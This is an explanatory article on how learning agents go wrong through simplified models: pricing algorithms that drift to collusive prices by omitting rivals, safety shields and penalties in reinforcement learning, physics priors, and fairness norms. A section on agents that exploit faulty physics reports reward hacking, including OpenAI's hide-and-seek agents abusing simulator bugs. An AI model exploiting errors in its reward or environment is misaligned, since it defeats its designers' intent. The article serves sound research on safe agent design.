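
Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each faces the demand

$$q = 12 - 2p + 0.8r$$

where $p$ is the seller's own price and $r$ is its rival's. The Nash price is 3.75 and the monopoly price is 5. Each seller correctly assumes that its sales fall along a straight line as its price rises, but its model leaves out $r$.

Now suppose both sellers charged 4 in some weeks and 5 in others, always changing their prices together. Each sold 7.2 units at 4 and 6 units at 5. A seller that looks only at its own price concludes that it loses 1.2 sales when it raises its price by 1. If it had raised its price alone, it would have lost 2. The rival's increase saved it the other 0.8, but the seller attributes those sales to its customers' loyalty. The line through its two observations is $12 - 1.2p$, and the most profitable price on that line is 5.

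Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. To see how it works when prices move together only partly, let $k$ be the slope from a regression of the rival's price on the seller's own. If $k$ is 0.5, the rival's price was typically 0.50 higher in rounds when the seller's own price was 1 higher. With $\bar p$ and $\bar r$ as the average past prices, the rival's price is

$$r = \bar r + k\,(p - \bar p) + e$$

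where $e$ is the part of the rival's price that has no linear relation to the seller's own. Substituting this into the demand formula gives

$$q = \left[12 + 0.8\,(\bar r - k\bar p)\right] - (2 - 0.8k)\,p + 0.8e$$

The seller treats the last term as noise and fits the rest. It therefore estimates that each unit of price costs it $2 - 0.8k$ sales instead of 2. The price that maximises profit on the fitted line is

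$$p = \frac{12 + 0.8\,(\bar r - k\bar p)}{2\,(2 - 0.8k)}$$

Prices come to rest when this formula recommends the price that both sellers have been charging on average. Setting $p = \bar p = \bar r$ and solving gives

$$p = \frac{12}{3.2 - 0.8k}$$

The resting price is 3.75 when $k$ is 0, about 4.29 when $k$ is 0.5, and 5 when $k$ is 1. If prices tended to move in opposite directions, the resting price would be below the Nash price, with a minimum of 3 when $k$ is −1. Baek and colleagues show that for $k$ between 0 and 1, the bias leads sellers who care only about their own profit to the price they would charge if each also gave the other's profit a weight of $k$.

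A seller can't detect the error from its sales at the resting price, because the fitted line is wrong only about prices the seller isn't charging. When $k$ is 0.5, the line predicts sales of about 6.86 at a price of 4.29, which is exactly what each seller sells. When both sellers charge 5, each earns 30 per round, compared with 28.1 at the Nash price. Either could earn 32 by cutting its price to 4 while the other stayed at 5, but its model predicts that the cut would earn only 28.8.

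### How independent experiments lead to correlated prices

These high resting prices are possible only if sellers' past prices moved together. In the case closest to this one, Cooper and colleagues themselves constructed, for each target price, three rounds of past prices that would make the sellers stop there. This shows which prices can last, but not which ones sellers are likely to reach.

Baek and colleagues started from a history in which the sellers' prices are uncorrelated. Each seller first charges random prices around some average, independently of the other. It then stops experimenting, and in every round it refits its line to its whole record and charges the best price according to that line. Since $k$ starts at 0, we might expect the sellers to find the Nash price.

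Suppose both sellers in the example explored for 50 rounds around an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $k$ at 0, the first fit is correct about the slope, and each seller charges its true best reply to the rival's average price, $(12 + 0.8 \times 3)/4 = 3.60$. But both have now raised their prices by 0.60 above their averages in the same round, and that joint move enters both records. Repeating the calculation without any noise in sales gives these prices:

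| Round after exploration | $k$ in the seller's record | Price both sellers charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3.74 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 4.22 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 4.37 |

By the third round, the price is above 3.75. Each joint increase makes customers look less sensitive to price, which leads to another joint increase.

The effect on $k$ is the same when both prices fall together. If both sellers had explored around 5, their first fits would have implied cutting their prices to 4. Prices that fall together are as correlated as prices that rise together, so demand again looks less sensitive to price, and prices stop falling early.

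Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation does not fade as more data comes in, and they consider this the main new step in their analysis. Suppose both sellers are charging less than their own past averages. For the correlation to weaken, one seller's price would first have to rise above its average. When its price equals its average, a new observation at that price changes neither the average nor the seller's estimated slope. Only the rival's average price is still changing, and its fall reduces the seller's estimated demand. The seller's recommended price therefore falls too, so it can't cross its average. The same argument applies in reverse to two sellers whose prices are rising.

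Giving the sellers a correct estimate at the start doesn't help. Baek and colleagues show that the exploratory rounds are equivalent to a prior belief that the designer gives each seller. In the example, this belief has the true slope of −2 and the right sales level for the rival's average price. A seller that updates it by the standard rules of probability follows the same path. The seller starts with an accurate belief and moves away from it, because its model lets it account for the effect of the rival's price only by changing the slope.

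### How far prices rise

The general theorem covers any number of similar sellers with linear demand, in the limit where both the exploratory phase and the later phase are long. The outcome depends on how each seller's average exploratory price compares with its best reply to the others' average. If every seller explored above its best reply, all prices stay above the Nash price throughout the later phase. If every seller explored below its best reply, prices start low but exceed the Nash price after a finite time.

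In the example, the best reply to a rival's average price $r$ is $3 + 0.2r$. Two sellers that explored around 3.2 and 3.6 meet the second condition, because their best replies are 3.72 and 3.64, both higher than the prices they explored. Sellers that explored around 3.2 and 4.5 meet neither condition. Initially, the first would raise its price to 3.90 and the second would cut its price to 3.64. The theorem therefore applies when sellers explored at similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, and the prices can differ more when they are further from it.

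Such starting points are common. If two sellers draw their average exploratory prices at random from a range that includes the Nash price, the chance of meeting one of the conditions is at least 25 percent for any demand of this kind, and at least 40 percent for the demand in the example. Two sellers that start elsewhere end up at prices that meet one of the conditions or lie on its boundary. If they explore again around those prices, their prices will go above the Nash price in the next round of pricing.

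For sellers that all explore around the same price $s$, Baek and colleagues also calculate how far prices rise. The result holds in the limit where the exploratory prices vary very little and the later phase is very long. For the market in the example, it gives three cases:

- If $s$ is below 3.75, prices rise to the monopoly price of 5.
- If $s$ is between 3.75 and 5, prices end at $s$.
- If $s$ is above 5, prices fall to 5 and stop.

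This follows from the resting-price formula. Sellers that explored around 4.5 start cutting prices together, which raises $k$. Once $k$ reaches 0.67, the recommended price is 4.5 again and they stop. When exploratory prices hardly vary, a tiny joint move raises $k$ that far, so they stop almost where they began. Sellers that explored around 3 have no such stopping point, because every value of $k$ from 0 to 1 gives a resting price of at least 3.75. They keep raising prices together until joint moves dominate their records and $k$ is close to 1.

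A history of low prices can lead two firms to the monopoly price. A regulator who saw them start out below the competitive level would have little reason to expect this.

Chance matters more when there are fewer data. In one simulated market, the Nash price was 0.667 and the monopoly price was 1. Two sellers spent the first 100 rounds trying prices around 0.66. After another 9,900 rounds, about a quarter of the runs were still near the Nash price, and the rest had moved close to the monopoly price. Varying the exploratory prices more moved outcomes towards the Nash price, because it gave each seller more evidence unrelated to its rival.

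The error mostly favours sellers. Baek and colleagues calculated outcomes for ten sellers that drew their exploratory averages from a shared range. The average final price was above the Nash price for 78.6 percent of the ranges tested. Across those ranges, it varied from 0.652, just below the Nash price, to the monopoly price.

### A simulation of Boston rents

Real markets have many different products and customers, and demand rarely follows a straight line. To test whether the result still holds under these conditions, Baek and colleagues simulated the rental market in the core of Greater Boston. They used census data to construct 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households, and took the households' preferences from a published study of apartment rents. Each rental acts as a separate firm. It fits a curve to its own past rents and market shares, ignores all other rents,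 and charges the best rent according to the curve.

To give the simulation a Nash benchmark, Baek and colleagues chose each rental's costs so that the observed rents were the Nash equilibrium. With those costs, the monopoly rents are about 25 percent higher than the observed rents. The simulation can therefore show only what this pricing method would do to rents that started out competitive, not whether actual Boston rents are too high.

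Rents were exploratory for 50 rounds and then set from each rental's fitted curve for 450. The average exploratory rent ranged from 20 percent below the observed level to 30 percent above it. As in the theory, final rents were lowest when exploration centred on the Nash level and higher when it centred on either side. The median final rent was above the Nash level across most of the range, and even the 10th percentile was above it except when exploration centred close to the Nash level. Rents rose less when exploratory rents varied more between rentals or within each one.

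Rents were already above the Nash level after five rounds of fitted pricing, and most of the increase came within the first 50. Fifty rounds would take about four years if a landlord reset its rents every month. This is much faster than the 850,000 rounds that the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues needed, so fitted pricing could plausibly raise rents even in a market where prices change slowly.

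### When the same omission leads to competitive prices

After the sellers in these results stop experimenting, their only new evidence comes from price changes they make at the same time as each other. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers that make the same omission but keep experimenting. In each batch, a seller keeps a central price and tries prices slightly above and below it. It then fits a straight line to the data from that batch alone and moves its central price part of the way towards the price recommended by the fit. Over time, the batches get longer and the experiments smaller.

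If sellers experiment independently, prices converge to the Nash price, provided each seller's sales depend strongly enough on its own price compared with its rivals'. Central prices stay fixed during a batch, so the sellers' gradual joint movements never enter the data. The data contain only price changes from the experiments, which are unrelated across sellers. This keeps $k$ at 0, so each seller estimates the slope correctly even though its model still leaves out the rival.

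The result depends on the experiments being independent. If two sellers switch between test prices in sync, $k$ is 1, and their prices in the example would go to 5. Partial overlap has a smaller effect. Suppose both sellers use the same repricing software, which gives each of them a 75 percent chance of choosing its higher test price in half of all rounds and a 25 percent chance in the other rounds. By Light and Wang's formula, $k$ is then 0.25 and the price settles at 4.00. They consider such overlap realistic because Amazon limits how often programs can update prices and many repricing tools reset prices at night.

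In Wu and Zeevi (2026), *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, sellers fit their lines to their entire records, as in the model of Baek and colleagues, but keep adding random changes to their prices. Sales are also noisy. When the random changes stay the same size, prices converge to the Nash price. The proof requires these changes to be large relative to the effect of the omitted prices, but in 18 simulated markets prices moved toward the Nash price even with changes far smaller than the proof requires.

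When the random changes shrink over time, each seller's average price still settles, but where it settles depends partly on chance. Under identical settings, one simulated pair of sellers ended near the Nash price, another near the monopoly price and a third in between. This matters in practice because the standard advice for a monopolist is to reduce experiments over time, since each test loses money and there is eventually little left to learn. A designer who follows it in a competitive market makes the monopoly assumption twice, in the demand model and in the schedule of experiments.

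Prices also depend on whether the two sellers reduce their experiments at the same rate. When they did, most simulated pairs ended above the Nash price. When one seller reduced its experiments much more slowly than the other, prices clustered around the Nash price. Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices are fragile because sellers are unlikely to match schedules without coordinating. That may be too optimistic for firms that share pricing software, which could give them the same schedule.

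In the example, continuing to experiment with random changes of variance $v$ reduces a seller's average profit by $2v$ per round. In one market that Wu and Zeevi simulated, with five identical sellers, the experiments cost roughly 2 to 8 percent of revenue. A seller that included its rivals' prices in its model could experiment less over time and still reach the Nash price, avoiding most of this cost.

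*Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* (Meylahn and den Boer, 2022) gives another case where the omission leads to competition. Two firms can independently run the paper's algorithm, which takes prices to the level that maximises joint revenue if both firms gain from this, and to a competitive equilibrium otherwise. The paper proves the competitive result for firms that use a monopolist's demand model. This supports the conjecture that Cooper and colleagues had questioned, but only for this algorithm. The high prices come from a component that Meylahn and den Boer built to find them.

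### Noise that keeps sellers apart

A seller without a demand model can still ignore its rival. The UCB sellers that Hansen and colleagues study have no such model, but they treat the average profit from each price as a property of that price alone. If the rival's price changes, they register the resulting change in profit as noise. As noted earlier, a seller without a demand model cannot have a wrong one, but it can still make a wrong assumption about what its profit depends on.

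Hansen and colleagues simulated two sellers choosing among 91 prices for two million rounds, and varied only the amount of noise in profits. The Nash price was 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. With the most noise, the median final price was 0.47, and the two sellers' prices were within one cent of each other in 3 percent of runs. With the least noise, the median was 0.75, and 69 percent of runs ended with prices that close. Each seller then earned only 81 percent of what it could have earned against its rival's final prices.

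With two prices and no noise, the sellers provably charge identical prices from the third round onwards. Each seller tries both prices once in the first two rounds. Whether they try them in the same order or in opposite orders, both end up with the same record, so their programs make the same choice in every later round. Neither undercuts the other after that, and the share of rounds at the low price falls to zero.

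Noise and random exploration both break this pattern by giving the two sellers different records. When the sellers instead chose a random price in 1 percent of rounds and the price with the best average in the rest, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

Data from Amazon fit this explanation but don't establish it. Hansen and colleagues compared the top two sellers of 830 products and used day-to-day variation in new reviews as a rough measure of noise in demand. For products with the steadiest reviews, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to those of other sellers. Shared costs could also make prices move together, and the data don't include costs or the sellers' algorithms.

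Noisy demand protects buyers less when sellers fit a line to a long record of past rounds. The noise in individual rounds largely averages out, so two sellers with similar histories still calculate similar prices. This probably explains why Baek and colleagues found high prices despite noisy sales, as did Wu and Zeevi when sellers experimented less over time. Noise in sales helps buyers only if it makes sellers' prices vary independently of each other.

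### Which simplifications are safe

An agent can correct a wrong model by refitting it as it acts. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, consider a single seller that fits a straight line to demand that may be curved. Suppose true demand is $10e^{-p/2}$, so the best price is 2, and the seller starts at 3. If the seller fits a line that matches the curve around 3, the best price under that line is 2.50. Refitting around 2.50 gives 2.25, and each further fit halves the remaining distance to 2. The line mispredicts demand at distant prices, but the seller only needs the slope near its current price, which it measures again after each price change.

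An omitted competitor is more dangerous because using the model changes the data it is fitted to. As sellers act on their fitted lines, their prices move together, which makes the lines more wrong. Omitting a factor matters when it varies with the seller's own price, so a firm can leave the weather out of its model if it doesn't set prices by the weather. The downward-demand rule of Asker and colleagues avoids the problem by comparing prices within a single round, where the rival's price is fixed.

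The obvious repair is to add competitors' prices to the model. If every seller does so for every competitor, the bias disappears even when experiments are correlated, as Light and Wang show. But a partial repair can overshoot. Suppose two small sellers both track a large one but not each other. The correlation between experiments is 0.6 between each small seller and the large one, and 0.2 between the two small sellers. Once a small seller has accounted for the large seller's price, the other small seller's price tends to move against its own. If all experiments vary equally, the slope is

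$$k = \frac{0.2 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.6} = -0.25$$

Customers now look more sensitive to price than they are, and prices can settle below the Nash price. This mistake benefits buyers, but the sellers would have done better with the full model or, in this case, with no correction.

A firm that cannot observe its competitors can still test its model with its own data. It can randomise its price for a period and compare the demand slope estimated from those rounds alone with the slope estimated from its full record. In the market with demand $12 - 2p + 0.8r$, a firm that had settled at a price of 5 would find that raising its price by 1 reduced sales by about 2 in the randomised rounds, compared with the 1.2 estimated from its full record.

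## Safety limits and physical models during exploration

A firm with a wrong demand model can discover the error by randomising its prices for a while and losing some profit, but a robot that tests whether a ledge will hold its weight may fall and be unable to try again. The case for built-in knowledge is therefore stronger for physical machines than for firms, although errors in that knowledge can also do more harm in machines.

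Designers have three main ways to keep a learning agent out of danger. They can penalise accidents and let the agent learn to avoid them, calculate which actions are too risky and block them, or build the laws of motion into the agent.

### Learning about danger from penalties

An agent that learns about danger only from penalties must have accidents to learn from, and it may keep having them after it has learned its task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid where slippery tiles could carry it into lava. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Its rewards rose to a reasonable level, but it kept falling in throughout training.

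A larger penalty for accidents doesn't always help, because the agent maximises its total reward and other rewards can outweigh the penalty. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. Excluding penalties, the average reward was 9.57 on the risky road and 5.12 on the safe one. Despite a strong penalty for accidents, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1 percent of its episodes were unsafe.

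A designer can also set a limit on accidents and let the size of the penalty adjust. If $J$ is the expected reward, $C$ the expected number of accidents and $d$ the limit, the agent maximises

$$J - \lambda\,(C - d)$$

The training program raises the weight $\lambda$ when accidents exceed the limit and lowers the weight when they fall below it. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the weight rises only after accidents have happened. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such methods often work well but cannot guarantee safety at any particular time.

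### How a shield works

A shield blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, so the agent doesn't need accidents to learn what to avoid. Suppose a factory robot delivers parts across an aisle that forklifts use. At the edge of the aisle, it can cross or wait.

The designer starts with a model of the environment that only has to include what matters for safety. It includes the positions of the robot and the forklifts, but not the parts the robot is carrying. In this model, the robot gets across 98 percent of the time and stalls in the middle the other 2 percent.

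The designer then states the safety requirement, which here is that the robot must not collide with a forklift. A program uses the model to calculate the risk of each action, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, and $m(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of a collision from $s'$. A robot that has crossed is safe, so $m$ is 0. Suppose a stalled robot gets hit half the time whatever it does, so $m$ is 0.5. The risk of crossing is then 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent, while the risk of waiting is 0.

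Finally, the designer sets a threshold, say 2 percent per crossing. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below the threshold, so the robot may cross or wait, and it learns from its rewards which is better. Pranger and Könighofer describe enforcing the threshold with either a pre-shield, which removes blocked actions from the agent's options, or a post-shield, which lets the agent choose freely and replaces a blocked choice with a safe one, such as braking. If every action exceeds the threshold, as for a stalled robot, their pre-shield allows only the least risky actions.

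Pranger and Könighofer tried shields with thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent in the lava grid. With both, the agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava.

### When the model underestimates the risk

Suppose the factory floor is dusty and the robot stalls in 10 percent of crossings. The true risk is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 percent, but the shield still uses the model's 1 percent and allows the crossing. According to the model, the chance of at least one collision in ten crossings is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10 percent. The true chance is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent.

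A robust shield reduces this danger by using a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. For example, if the designer knows only that the robot stalls in 1 to 12 percent of crossings, the risk of crossing is between 0.5 and 6 percent. A robust shield uses the upper end, which is above the 2 percent threshold, and blocks the crossing. If the true risk is 1 percent, the robot loses a route that was safe enough.

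More data can make this route available again. Suppose the robot stalls twice in 100 test crossings. By a standard 95 percent confidence interval, the stall rate could be as high as 7 percent. The worst-case risk is then 3.5 percent, so the shield blocks the crossing. If the robot stalls 8 times in 400 crossings, the upper end of the interval falls to 3.9 percent and the worst-case risk to just under 2 percent, so the shield allows it. But if those tests were run on the real factory floor, the eight stalls would have caused about four collisions. A robust shield is therefore most useful when the designer already has records or a realistic simulator.

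### What a robust shield can guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a guarantee for this idea. Their method samples the results of each action, calculates a range for every transition probability, and builds a shield for the worst case within those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, any agent that obeys the shield stays within the designer's risk limit during and after training. In their experiments, they made the ranges wide enough to contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence.

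Their limit applies to a whole run, which matters because small risks add up. A robot that made ten crossings at 2 percent risk each would have an 18 percent chance of a collision, even with a correct model. The shield prevents this by keeping a risk budget. Suppose the budget is 5 percent and each crossing has a worst-case risk of 2 percent. After one safe crossing, the remaining budget $v$ satisfies $0.02 + 0.98v = 0.05$, so it is about 3.1 percent. After a second, it is about 1.1 percent, too little for a third. The shield could still let the robot cross with a probability of about one half, since that halves the risk.

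The guarantee also depends on built-in knowledge, even when the shield learns its probabilities from data. The number of safety-relevant situations must be finite. The designer must also know beforehand either which outcomes are possible or the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have, because sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. Even if no forklift reversed in 10,000 samples, one might still do so once in a million.

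Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six small problems, including a version of Pac-Man in which the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The safety model left out the coins, which reduced it to 4,624 situations. With small and moderate samples, agents with shields based on single estimates earned high rewards but often broke the risk limit. Agents with robust shields kept to the limit but earned less until the samples grew. In a slippery version of the game, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, the evidence that a robust shield can keep to a strict limit comes more from the proof than from the experiments.

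### Learning the model during training

Some machines have neither a simulator nor past records. Brorholt and colleagues start with an agent whose shield has a list of possible transitions but no data on how likely they are. The agent collects data as it learns its task, and the program recalculates the ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The threshold is a 5 percent risk within the next 100 steps. The results below are averages over 100 training runs, and rewards are not comparable across rows:

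| Environment | The agent's task | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Avoid a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Get past a predator without slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals without falling into holes | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a risky one that pays more | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 4.0% |

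In the gravity environment, an agent with no shield earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2 percent of its episodes were unsafe. An agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86, and 4.5 percent of its episodes were unsafe. At a similar level of safety, an agent that did not know the probabilities earned less than half as much reward as one that did.

The aircraft result is above the 5 percent threshold. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so often every action looked too risky, and the shield fell back on the ones that looked least dangerous, which were often just the most familiar. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent may find a mediocre route early and gather data on it, which narrows the ranges there. The shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if a safer one exists among the situations it has hardly visited. Too much caution can therefore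 make an agent less safe, as well as reducing its reward. Asker and colleagues' sellers were in a similar position, because they never returned to a price they had wrongly given up on.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent pick a random action in 5 percent of steps, even one the shield would block. Agents without this exception missed better routes in the antlion and gravity environments, but allowing it means the agent takes some risks during training that the shield was meant to prevent.

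The results also depend on how many steps ahead the shield calculates the risk:

| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

A shield that checks 75 steps ahead allows the risky road, so most of the danger there apparently lies further away. By the time the danger is within 75 steps, the agent can no longer turn back. This distance may also explain why penalties failed on the same road. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 that lies 75 steps ahead counts for less than 0.4 when the agent chooses its road.

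Conditions can also change after the model is built. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers the current dynamics while the agent acts, and blocks more actions when its predictions are uncertain. The shield consistently reduced safety violations in simulation, but it needs a dataset collected beforehand, and its guarantee holds only for certain kinds of safety cost.

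### Building in the laws of motion

Knowledge of physics can help an agent predict what its actions will do, without forbidding any of them. In *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by whether the physics enters through the data, the structure of the neural network, or the quantity that training minimises. They warn that stronger assumptions can stop a model from representing behaviour that departs from the assumed laws.

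Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, compared standard model-free learners with versions that received an extra training penalty for breaking the equations of motion. For an arm with a single joint and a mass $m$ at distance $l$, the equation is

$$\tau = m l^2\,\ddot\theta + m g l \cos\theta$$

where $\tau$ is the torque, $\theta$ the angle above horizontal, $\ddot\theta$ its acceleration and $g$ the strength of gravity. Suppose the mass is 1 kg, the distance is 0.5 m, and the arm is horizontal. An upward acceleration of 2 radians per second squared requires a torque of about 5.4 newton metres. If a neural network predicts this acceleration from a torque of 4, the mismatch is 1.4. Training penalises the square of the mismatch, which pushes the agent towards physically consistent actions.

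The tests used a simulated seven-joint robot arm, with five training runs per method. On a reaching task, one standard learner needed 24,250 steps to succeed 95 percent of the time and finished 7.55 mm from the target on average. With the physics penalty, it needed 13,250 steps and finished 2.15 mm away. On a harder task, sliding a block to a target beyond the arm's reach, the success rate rose from 85 to 92 percent with the penalty, and the average error fell from 50.2 to 20.1 mm.

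These figures measure skill and speed of learning, not accidents. The physics also came from the same file that ran the simulation, so it matched the simulation exactly. Chandra and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on an accurate simulator.

Better predictions don't always lead to safer decisions. *Knowing What You Carry* (2026) tests a planner for vehicles that carry tanks of liquid, which can slosh and tip them over. Adding physics made the predictions more accurate when training data was scarce. But the planner with physics made 11 avoidable unsafe choices and the one without made 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The planner with physics also covered 1.45 metres less ground. In an earlier, smaller test, it made 5 unsafe choices and the one without physics made 1.

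One possible reason is that overall accuracy includes many details that don't affect the decision. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) introduced controlled errors into 48 planning models for a task in which an agent must pick up a key. Some models had total errors within 1 percent of each other, but the agent's success rate differed by 60 percentage points depending on whether the errors affected the features the task depended on. For the factory robot, a small error in the stall rate could matter more than a large error in how fast it crosses the aisle.

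### When the physics is wrong

In the single-joint example, suppose the arm is holding a 0.2 kg part that the equation leaves out. The correct torque is now about 6.5, but the penalty is still lowest at 5.4, so it pushes the agent to lift too weakly during training. The agent can still learn the right torque if its rewards outweigh the penalty. A shield that uses the same incorrect equation might block the right torque altogether.

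*Phys2Real* (2025) reports a test with deliberately wrong physics. A robot had to push a T-shaped block, weighted at one end, using a supplied estimate of the block's centre of mass. The experimenters moved the estimate progressively further from the true position, over a range of 8 cm, and ran 12 trials at each setting. With the worst estimate, a robot that relied on the supplied value succeeded in 4 trials. A robot that corrected the estimate from the results of its own pushes succeeded in 10, and in at least 8 at every other setting. There were few trials, and the comparison doesn't include a robot with no estimate, so it cannot show whether wrong physics is worse than none.

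Built-in physics helps agents cope with some changes after training but not others. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) trained simulated runners and then changed their environment. When gravity increased by half, the runner that had used physics to guide its exploration kept 84 percent of its score, compared with 71 to 78 percent for three others. When friction doubled, the physics-guided runner kept 65 percent on average, with large differences between runs, while the best of the others kept 92 percent.

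A designer who expects a physical model to be incomplete can let the agent correct it from data. In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) taught a model car to park in reverse by drifting, starting from simple equations that leave out how tyres slide. Their method assumes that the car's true motion equals the equations' prediction plus an unknown error. It stays close to the equations when data is scarce and learns the error as data accumulates. The car needed about half as many episodes as one that started without the equations. In a separate test on a pendulum, using equations that left out friction and air resistance, removing the error term made predictions worse when data was plentiful.

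### Agents that exploit faulty physics

A learner searches for whatever earns reward, including ways to exploit a simulator's errors, so those errors do not act like random noise. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that agents can use them to earn high rewards in the model and then fail catastrophically in reality. Chandra and colleagues describe mild cases, such as robot arms that jitter to exploit small errors in how the simulator calculates motion from one time step to the next.

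In the best-known case, from 2019, OpenAI trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Seekers then discovered that they could stand on a box, grab it, and ride it across the floor to the shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Some hiders exploited errors in how the simulation handled collisions to force the ramps out of the play area.

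The designers wanted the teams to compete, but not by exploiting errors in the physics. Neither team's learning was at fault, since the exploits did earn more reward in that world, and a better learner might have found them sooner. A shield would have stopped the exploits only if someone had thought to list them as unsafe, while correcting the physics would have removed them for both teams.

### Shields for several agents

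A shield for one agent treats other agents as part of the environment, which becomes a problem if they are learning too. Suppose the forklifts in the factory learn that the robot usually waits for them and stop slowing down at the aisle. A stalled robot is now more likely to get hit than the shield's model predicts, even if the model was accurate at first. The guarantee from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the true probabilities stay the same.

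One solution is to assume that other agents will act in the most harmful way they can. Pranger and Könighofer built a shield for an agent that had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shield blocked every action that could lead to capture if the opponent played perfectly. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while an agent without a shield kept getting caught and received little reward. The opponent only followed a fixed patrol route, so the shield was more cautious than necessary, but it still let the agent complete the task in this environment.

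In other environments, the same caution can stop every agent from moving. Suppose two robots arrive at a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The first one through earns 2 and the other earns 1, but they crash if both enter at once. If each robot's shield is designed on the assumption that the other might enter at any moment, the shields prevent a crash, but neither robot can go and both earn nothing.

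A joint shield avoids the standstill by blocking only the combination in which both robots enter. But joint shields quickly become too large to calculate as agents are added. If each of ten cars can be in 100 situations, together they can be in $100^{10}$ combinations. Pranger and Könighofer point to a 2025 method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling that gives each agent its own shield. Each shield guarantees part of the overall requirement and relies on the other agents to keep their parts. In a line of cars, for example, each car could keep a safe gap on the assumption that the car ahead will not brake harder than an agreed limit. This works if every car has a suitable shield, but a human driver in the line might brake harder than the limit.

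Even with a perfect joint shield, the agents can reach more than one safe outcome. At the doorway, either one robot always goes first or the other does. Both equilibria are safe, but the robot that always goes second earns half as much as the other. Which equilibrium they reach may depend on how the shield handles conflicts. If both robots try to enter, it has to stop one of them, and if it always stops the same one, that determines who goes first.

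The same is true of a price cap. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, a cap of 1.70 would rule out the monopoly price, but patient sellers could still settle at either the cap or the Nash price.

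## Norms and social preferences built into agents

A shield or a price cap rules out some outcomes and leaves the agents to settle on one of the rest. A designer can also change which outcomes the agents prefer by building in a norm such as "don't earn much more than the others". The effect depends on whom the norm covers. A norm of cooperation among agents fishing the same lake protects everyone who depends on the fish, but the same norm between two sellers can lead to the monopoly price because it doesn't cover the buyers.

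### Apples, fines and fairness

In early experiments, researchers looked for norms that would prevent overuse of a shared resource. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had pairs of Q-learners with neural networks collect apples for a reward of 1 each. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward itself, but it left more apples for the shooter. The agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or hits removed a rival for a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful. Agents that learn from reward alone therefore defect mainly when defecting brings a high reward.

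A year later, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They adapted it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. With $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0)$$

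Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward in the current step, and $e_i$ is a running total of its rewards in which older ones count for less. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind the others and $\beta$ the penalty for being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy and guilt. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and an agent's running total is 10 higher than that of each of four others, the agent loses 0.5, half the value of an apple, in every step while the gap lasts.

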